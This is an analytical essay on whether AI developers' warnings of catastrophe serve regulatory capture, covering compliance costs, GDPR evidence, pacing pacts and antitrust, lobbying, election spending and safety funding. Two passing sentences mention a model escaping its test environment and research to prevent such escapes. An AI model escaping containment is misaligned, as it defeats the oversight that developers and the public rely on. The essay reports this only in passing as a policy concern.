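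Amodei's answer is to test frontier models more strictly than less capable ones. A challenger would face lighter tests while catching up, and the strictest tests only once its model was among the best. This would help, but those tests would begin just as the challenger became a serious competitor, when it would probably have less money than the leaders.

Safety rules would protect established firms even more if only a few companies could get a licence to develop AI. In June, Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*). Few companies are allowed to handle nuclear materials, and hardly anyone thinks more start-ups should be. If AI became that dangerous, limiting the number of developers could be good policy and also extremely profitable for those with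 a licence.

Some rules would shut out a type of rival no matter how much it spent on complying. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models often can't monitor how people use their models, and can't guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, because anyone who downloads a model can remove them cheaply. A rule requiring either would be a moderate expense for Anthropic and OpenAI but would amount to a ban for an open-weight developer. Such a rule may address a real danger, which makes this the hardest kind of protection to argue about. Amodei says that the right rules can deal with the specific risks of open weights while leaving room for them.

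Customers can also undo the benefit of an exemption. A bank that buys AI may ask every supplier for the audit that the law requires only of large ones, because using one checklist is easier. A small supplier then has to pay the $5 million or lose the sale. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that the thresholds spare them the burden of compliance.

### Evidence from data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied recent case of a broad rule for a digital industry. It restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, and small firms get only minor exemptions.

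After the GDPR took effect, concentration rose at first among the companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and similar tools. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the first week, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, which raised the standard index of concentration (the sum of the squares of firms' market shares) by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, though they persisted in one category, advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

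Christian Peukert and colleagues, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. All suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and increased its market share in advertising and analytics. Websites not bound by the GDPR also cut back on suppliers. This is evidence that a rule can change whom businesses buy from even when it does not apply to them, as start-ups fear will happen with AI.

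The reported effects on apps are larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They conclude that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half. The law applied across the store at once, so they had no good comparison group of unaffected apps, and other changes at Google could explain part of the fall. Many apps in any store have hardly any users, so losing a third of them matters less than it seems. The fall in entry is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps would have succeeded.

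Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect, so that a worldwide boom or slump would affect both groups. The first version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018) found that the number of weekly deals for European firms fell by 17.6 per cent, and the amount raised in the average deal by 39.6 per cent, relative to American firms. These results cover only the first few months, when investors were most uncertain about how regulators would apply the law.

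Together, these studies are strong evidence that a rule written to restrain large technology companies can hurt their smaller rivals more. They don't show that the large companies wanted the GDPR. Much of the effect came from making websites potentially liable for what their suppliers did with visitors' data, since dropping a little-known supplier was an easy way to reduce that risk. AI safety laws mostly lack this kind of liability.

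### How much of this applies to AI

The need for computing power already keeps most firms out of frontier AI. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe the worry that AI, like the railways, has high fixed costs and low marginal costs, because training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap. More users may also supply more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. They reject the conclusion that one firm must end up with the whole market. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes parts of the AI supply chain as already monopolistic or oligopolistic. Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate power, but he attributes this to returns to scale, not regulation.

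This barrier makes compliance costs less important at the frontier. A $5 million compliance bill adds only 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, while a $5,000 legal bill adds 25 per cent to the cost of a $20,000 app and may well end the project. The app study is therefore a poor guide to how SB 53 will affect companies that train frontier models, even leaving aside the law's revenue threshold.

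It is a better guide to what could happen to the thousands of small firms that build products on other companies' models. If lawmakers extended safety duties to these firms, many would be in the same position as app makers in 2018. The results for website suppliers apply more widely, because nervous customers in any market might prefer a well-known supplier.

The cost of complying with existing state laws probably does little to protect established developers from rivals. Rules that delay a release or forbid open weights could protect them much more.

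### Agreeing to slow down

An agreement to slow AI development could protect a leader even if complying cost nothing. Suppose a leading developer's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a rival's scores 90, and both improve by 5 points a month. After three months under different rules, they would stand as follows:

| Rule | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 115 | 105 | 10 |
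| Both pause | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Both go at half speed | 107.5 | 97.5 | 10 |
| Nobody may pass 105 | 105 | 105 | 0 |
| Leader may gain only 2 points a month | 106 | 105 | 1 |

Without a limit, the gap stays at 10 only because the example assumes both firms improve steadily. In practice the rival might have a breakthrough and overtake the leader, and a pause removes that chance. A pause would also save both firms money on training, and they could sell each model for longer before it went out of date. But a ceiling, or a limit on the leader alone, lets the rival catch up. Whether "pacing" protects the leader therefore depends almost entirely on which kind of limit people mean.

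In the second of the three steps in his September essay, Amodei asks frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. He also writes that pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A critic would accuse him of wanting roughly that outcome. On X he gave a different account, saying that Anthropic would prefer limits that apply to the very best models and not to those catching up. He says this would hurt the frontier companies' business and help challengers.

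Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is currently winning the race, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei wants the government to require tests that Anthropic already runs, so competitors would have more to change. Karpf's description of the incentive is fair, but it doesn't show that the tests are a bad idea, since a company that takes safety seriously would also already be doing what it recommends.

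### The antitrust problem

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. They argue that slower progress reduces the value of a paid subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

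*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that this sequence proves the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

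The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. Public statements of agreement may be weak evidence of a pact, since three chief executives can endorse an essay without promising each other anything.

The companies face a real legal problem whether or not this suit succeeds. In June, before the essay appeared, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explained that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, which is called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A pact to stop developing and releasing models looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

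Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others then pause work on similar models:

- If each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor that can trigger a pause, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one firm's failed test still restricts another firm's output.
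- If the developers sign a formal agreement with each other, a court may condemn it outright.

Verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but they also make it easier to prove that the developers had an agreement. Courts may not accept safety as a defence. When engineers tried to justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more generous about catastrophic risks to outsiders, but a company would still have to expect years of litigation, and triple damages if it lost.

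### Should the companies get an exemption?

Calls for some legal protection began before September. In August, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argued in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* for a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Felstead (2025) had made a similar case for joint testing, shared information and pooled resources in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. These activities restrict competition much less than a pause does. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that the idea had also reached Congress.

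Opposition to antitrust relief for AI companies is unusually broad. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the liberal *Washington Monthly*. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 also reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay proposes only a narrow waiver for conversations. The difference matters because engineers can compare notes on how a model escaped its test environment without discussing when anyone will release a product.

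Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests are less contradictory than he implies. A company that wanted everyone to slow down might ask for a law and, because laws take years, for an exemption that lets companies agree to slow down sooner. But a company that wanted to form a cartel would ask for the same exemption.

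The developers' best reply is that one firm can't slow a race by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its headline from a standard example in game theory. Suppose two firms each earn $30 billion if both slow down and $20 billion if both race. If only one races, it earns $40 billion and the other earns $10 billion. Whatever the other firm does, each earns $10 billion more by racing. So both race, and each earns $10 billion less than if both had slowed down.

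Past attempts to slow down fit this account. Felstead recalls the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, has since written that the company expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

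However, firms that want to fix prices face the same dilemma. Each earns more by undercutting the others, but they all earn more if they all keep prices high. The structure of the race therefore can't show whether an agreement to slow down is a safety measure or a cartel. That depends on how the agreement affects everyone else. A cartel's customers pay more, whereas the public could gain a great deal from slower AI if the dangers are as serious as Amodei and Coxon believe. Anyone deciding on an exemption has to judge how serious the danger is, using evidence that comes largely from the companies asking for the exemption.

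A firm can take some precautions without its rivals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up almost half of it. The company also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. A firm seems able to take steps of this size alone. It probably couldn't pause for a year alone, and the argument for coordination is strongest for measures on that scale.

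There are less drastic options than an exemption. Felstead's earlier Lawfare article suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, so it would help with shared research more than with a pause.

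Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to order developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The plaintiffs in the September suit say they do not object to companies asking for regulation. Amodei's November proposal for legal speed limits addresses the complaint about private deals, but a law that slowed every developer equally would preserve the leader's position just as a pact would. If Congress limited only the most capable models, as Amodei says he prefers, Anthropic's rivals would have a chance to catch up.

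## Have warnings of catastrophe moved policy where developers want it?

Sacks and other critics think developers warn of catastrophe to get legislatures to pass rules that protect established developers. This idea can be called the capture theory. Developers have been giving legislators these warnings since 2023, so we can now compare the warnings with what developers lobbied for and with the laws that followed.

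### How companies reach policymakers

Much of this influence happens in private. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, therefore asked people who see it at close range. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans, including past and present congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They contacted nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The most common answers were:

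- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and remedies officials discuss (15 of 17 interviews)
- advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13)
- academic capture, or shaping research through funding and access to computing power (10)
- information management, or choosing what to disclose and what to withhold (9)
- the status of executives and technical experts (7)
- media capture, for example through sponsored articles and events (7)

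Only four experts named donations and gifts. These numbers show what a small, non-random group thought important, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a law.

Warnings of catastrophe would count as agenda-setting, but the company stories that the experts described were mostly arguments against regulation. Companies told officials that rules would make America lose an arms race with China, or that safety and innovation were opposites. One expert described how companies promote "the builders", engineers who supposedly understand AI too well to be afraid of it. The experts' main worry about safety talk was that voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would become the template for legislation, which was a good prediction given the laws California and New York later passed.

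Wei and colleagues count any policy as capture if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so capture can include laws that companies have weakened as well as laws that shut out their rivals. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said that AI companies had no reason to seek protection because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars, which is still a good argument. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra and its competitors have to catch up.

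Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. Ball writes that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, even though he dislikes centralised regulation and might be expected to emphasise the danger of capture. He adds that large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

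Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The largest group of witnesses came from the technology industry. Leach found three recurring ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect American values. Senators often repeated these ideas without the witnesses' caveats. For example, Altman had said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

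Some witnesses warned of catastrophe, and Blumenthal took them seriously enough to say that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he said of the pause some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach looked for industry influence and gives examples instead of counts, so her paper can't show how common each idea was. Still, if developers were using fear to get strict laws, it is odd that a senator who shared the fear thought slowing down was unrealistic.

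In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial written comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited less than every other group except private individuals, which is not what we would expect if they were trying to overwhelm officials with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

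The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators. However, a developer can describe unpublished tests of its own model without citing anything, and officials may have nowhere else to learn about them. The study also groups frontier developers with every other business that commented. Tran and colleagues point out that companies have a much larger advantage in lobbying and testimony.

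### What developers asked for

On 16 May 2023 Altman told Blumenthal's subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke licences. Eight days later he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. In June Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had been lobbying European officials since 2022 to soften the Act. The company had argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system and should not face the strictest rules. The text the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, though it gave their makers separate duties.

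Altman could consistently believe that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that its successors would need a licence. But both positions spared the product OpenAI was selling, and the licence might have slowed anyone trying to catch up. By May 2025 he had changed his mind about the licence, and told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

Most of the American lobbying has been about state laws, and about pre-emption, which means a federal law that overrides them. OpenAI and Anthropic took these positions:

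| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024): safety plans and liability for models costing over $100 million to train | Opposed it in August | Asked for weaker enforcement in July; said in August, after amendments, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | The governor vetoed it in September |
| Proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws (Congress, 2025) | Had asked the White House in March for federal pre-emption | Opposed the ban in June | The Senate voted 99–1 in July to drop it |
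| California's SB 53 (2025) | Asked in August that firms be able to comply by following federal or EU rules instead | Endorsed it in September | The governor signed it in September |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Supported the final version in December | Criticised a draft in June; supported the final version in December | The governor signed it in December |

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, while Musk supported it. The bill would have applied only to very expensive models, so it would have cost start-ups little directly. If large developers mainly wanted rules that they could afford and small rivals couldn't, they might have tried to extend the bill to cheaper models. Instead, most of them tried to defeat it, as companies that don't want to be regulated usually do.

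Anthropic also sought a weaker version of SB 1047 than its later reputation suggests. It wanted California to drop a proposed agency and to punish companies mainly after something had gone wrong, instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed nearly the reverse. It said the federal government should be able to block dangerous models before release, with fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations.

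Amodei explains the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the proposal. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency first, and he says it helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He now thinks Claude Mythos Preview has made the danger clear enough for binding rules. His argument is reasonable, but it also means Anthropic asked for strict regulation only after becoming one of the richest companies in the field.

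Anthropic's June proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if their developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test could cover well-funded start-ups with nothing to sell, which are largely exempt from the state laws. Anthropic says that Congress should not override state laws on catastrophic risk unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. It also says that states should stay free to regulate matters such as child safety.

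In his essay of 30 November Amodei asked for more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a blog post on the essay, sets out the five rules, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
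- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Developers could not train or release models beyond set levels of capability unless safety and security had kept up.

Lotz quotes Amodei saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could mostly set stricter rules. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successor, but Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, takes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. A company might well accept a longer delay only if its rivals had to accept it too. It might also see little risk in recommending a law that it doesn't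 expect to pass.

So far developers have got only the mild laws. Lotz notes that states have led on AI regulation. Their laws on frontier models mostly require disclosure, which OpenAI and Anthropic were already providing in some form. Illinois will also require audits. The federal licence that Altman wanted in 2023 does not exist. The White House did respond to this autumn's warnings with an accord, but its commitments are voluntary. Amodei says it encourages companies to bring in outside evaluators.

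It is hard to say how much the developers' warnings contributed to any of this. Legislators also heard from academics and campaigners and could see for themselves what the models were doing. Amodei's statement that Anthropic helped pass three state laws is plausible, but companies and lobbyists like to take credit when laws pass.

### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay arguing that people were right to be somewhat afraid of AI, which he compared to a real and mysterious creature. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

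Amodei answered a week later in a public statement. He pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers. He also said Anthropic agreed with the administration on much of AI policy.

The argument about exemptions is stronger than the one about customers. The start-ups that buy Claude are mostly not the companies that a barrier to entry would keep out. Anthropic can value them as customers and still gain from a law that stops new developers from competing with it, because those customers would have fewer suppliers to choose from and Anthropic could charge them more.

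Sacks's claim about who caused the "frenzy" is weaker. Most state AI bills that year were about matters such as deepfakes, hiring and chatbots, not catastrophe. Anthropic had asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047, the most ambitious state bill about catastrophe, the previous summer.

Several of the developers' positions do fit the capture theory:

- Altman's licence is the best example, since licences tend to protect the companies that already hold them.
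- Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the former staffer's account of a company that wants its own practices written into law.
- Parekh reports that Amodei wants tighter export controls on China. They would hold back Chinese competitors, whatever their value for national security.

In his June essay, Amodei also asks drug regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and human trials. This could bring useful medicines to patients sooner, and it would also increase demand for AI without restricting any rival.

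Other positions are hard to reconcile with the theory. Fines based on worldwide revenue would fall most heavily on the largest companies. A power to block internal training could stop Anthropic's next model while a less advanced competitor caught up. Amodei suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" could pay for a basic income if AI destroys enough jobs. Opposition to pre-emption is ambiguous evidence. A large company can follow many different state laws more easily than a small one, but the main laws on catastrophic risk mostly exempt small companies.

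Critics can make the capture theory fit almost anything if they count support for a strict law as an attempt to block rivals and opposition to it as an attempt to avoid regulation. Companies do lobby for both reasons, and Wei and colleagues' definition allows for both, but each needs different evidence. OpenAI's record since 2023 looks mostly like an attempt to avoid regulation. Anthropic's is more mixed, and its recent proposals, if Congress adopted them unchanged, would restrict the company itself more than the theory predicts. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's advocacy had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. The details that legislators eventually write into law will be better evidence about regulatory capture than anything he says about his motives.

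### Money in elections

Companies and their executives have also spent money to back candidates on opposing sides. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports candidates who want light national rules in place of state laws. Meta set up its own committees that summer and autumn to influence state elections.

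In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who want stronger safeguards on AI. The side that wanted fewer rules initially committed at least five times as much. This is evidence against the view that the industry as a whole is trying to frighten politicians into regulating it.

OpenAI's position was particularly confusing. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A few weeks later, OpenAI publicly supported the Act. Brockman donated to Leading the Future as an individual, and OpenAI said it was not funding super PACs itself. But whatever OpenAI's official position, a politician deciding whether to sponsor the next safety bill would surely notice what had happened to Bores.

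Anthropic's donation is better evidence of its preferences than another essay would be, because it can't recover money spent on the wrong candidates. But the sacrifice was small, since Anthropic announced the same day that it had raised $30 billion from investors, 1,500 times as much. The donation also fits either account of its motives, since a company would support friendly candidates whether it wanted safer AI or wanted to shape the rules.

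### The Pentagon dispute

A company that quarrels with the government can lose much more than $20 million. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use, and Amodei refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic was later labelled a "supply chain risk", a term previously associated with firms tied to foreign adversaries.

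The label put much more than the contract at risk, because companies that supply the military might also have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and its executives told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by as much as several billion dollars. A company asking a court for help has good reason to give a high estimate. Anthropic's revenue still rose thirteenfold in the first nine months of the year, so the damage was either smaller than the company feared or hidden by rapid growth. But Anthropic had taken a serious risk, and neither Amodei nor his investors could have known in February how well the year would go.

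The dispute was about what the military could do with an existing model, and Anthropic was not being punished for predicting extinction. Sacks's attack four months earlier suggests that relations were already bad, and Anthropic's warnings may have contributed to that. However, a developer could evidently warn of extinction and keep the government's business. Altman had signed a public statement in 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

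The dispute makes it harder to believe that Anthropic says whatever will please policymakers. It could have kept the contract by giving up two restrictions that most of its customers would never have noticed. But refusing may also have helped its reputation with the public and with recruits.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Warnings of catastrophe could help developers even if no law resulted, by drawing attention away from the harm AI does now. Shoker, who used to work at OpenAI, argued in September that such warnings lead people to neglect dangers such as military AI. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that investigates automated decision-making, puts more of the blame on the companies. It says talk of all-powerful future machines lets the firms behind today's systems avoid questions about discrimination, surveillance and their own power.

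Both versions assume that attention is limited, so people who worry more about extinction will worry less about everything else. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and published their analysis plans in advance. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits, then said how much various risks worried them.

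In large experiments, reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants in all the groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. These results are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction charge, that reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about immediate harms.

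The experiments didn't test a more political form of the claim, that warnings of catastrophe draw institutions' attention away from AI's present harms. A survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee that spends a day on rogue AI can't spend the same day on police use of facial recognition. Newspapers and charitable foundations also have to choose between subjects. In addition, participants read only a few headlines, which is very different from following months of coverage, and the experiments took place before the events of 2026 put extinction on the front pages.

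The evidence on legislators is mixed. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and, two weeks later, a law on companion chatbots, which several families blamed for their children's suicides. So a legislature can address both catastrophic risks and present harms in one session, though California's is large, nearly full-time and unusually interested in technology. Of the six Senate hearings that Leach studied, one was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, neither of which concerns extinction.

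Leach does think that the hearings neglected present harms, but she blames the promised benefits of AI. In her view, senators who expected it to cure cancer found it easier to accept scams, pollution and discrimination in return. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies diverted attention from military, police and surveillance uses by keeping the discussion on the text and images that chatbots produce. Shoker also worries about the neglect of military AI, but this expert attributed it to companies' talk about their ordinary products.

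## Who pays for alarm about AI, and who pays for dismissing it?

People outside AI companies also pay for arguments about AI risk. Sacks says rich donors manufactured the public's fear of AI, and people who share that fear say investors and political groups are paying for the backlash against it. Both charges are partly true. To judge either, a reader needs to know who gave the money, how much they have actually paid, who received it, and what the recipients would lose by changing their minds.

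Donors mostly fund people who already agree with them, so a grant can change public debate without changing anyone's beliefs. It lets some people argue their case full-time while others have to do it in their spare time. Money can also discourage people from changing their minds later, since the head of a research group who comes to think extinction is unlikely may have to lay off staff, and a lobbyist who comes to think it is likely will probably need a new job.

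### The money behind the warnings

Sacks took his evidence from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. According to Fortune (2025), she had documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The donors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She put their combined giving at more than $1 billion.

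Moskovitz's grantmaking organisation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replied that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on managing them. This answers the suggestion that it is hostile to technology, but the organisation didn't dispute that a few donors pay for much of the field.

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map with a much larger total, $2.879 billion. It adds together past grants, transfers between organisations and projected commitments. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to a fund, the fund passes $90 million of that to research groups, and the donor plans to give another $200 million later. Adding the three figures gives $390 million, but the donor has given only $100 million, of which the research groups have received $90 million.

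A single total also combines money for campaigns with money for technical research, such as ways to stop an AI system from escaping its test environment. Readers can't tell from a map of one side's funding whether that side is outspending the other.

Weiss-Blatt's count is still more careful than some others. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reported that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. The *New York Post* used these figures in an article about "AI doomerism". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls that article deceptive. Weiss-Blatt, who has good reason to look hard for such money, found less than half of the $5.9 billion, even including projections.

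The likely explanation is that these donors also fund many other causes. Coefficient Giving, for example, funds malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and scientific research. Stephen McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) that about $336 million of its grants, or 12 per cent of the total, had gone to AI safety by then. That share has probably grown, but grants for causes such as malaria prevention still shouldn't be counted as spending on AI risk. The Bull Moose report also gives a narrower figure, $611 million, for candidates, safety organisations and "dark money" groups, which don't have to name their donors. This is closer to a measure of influence, though it still mixes election donations with other kinds of giving.

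Even by the smaller estimates, the AI safety field is well funded and relies heavily on a few donors. If twenty safety groups with the same main donor sign a letter, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had different donors, because the donor may have chosen them for their views. The signatories may all be sincere, but a group that disagreed might never have received enough money to hire anyone.

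(Coefficient Giving publishes a list of its grants, which is partly why its critics can add them up. Groups that hide their donors are much harder to attack in this way.)

### Donors who own AI shares

Three of the four donors that Weiss-Blatt named have had a stake, directly or through a company, in Anthropic, one of the firms that their grantees criticise. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. Bankman-Fried's exchange invested about $500 million in Anthropic the next year.

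*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, objects to one such arrangement. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. The article accepts that SaferAI has downgraded ratings three times, which suggests that it isn't simply being friendly. But it points out that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy, and that a drug company's early investor could not fund a body that assesses the drug without disclosing the connection.

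AI safety budgets could soon be tied much more closely to AI shares. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). So far, only Anthropic has listed. The $40 billion would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends each year, but AI safety would receive only part of it.

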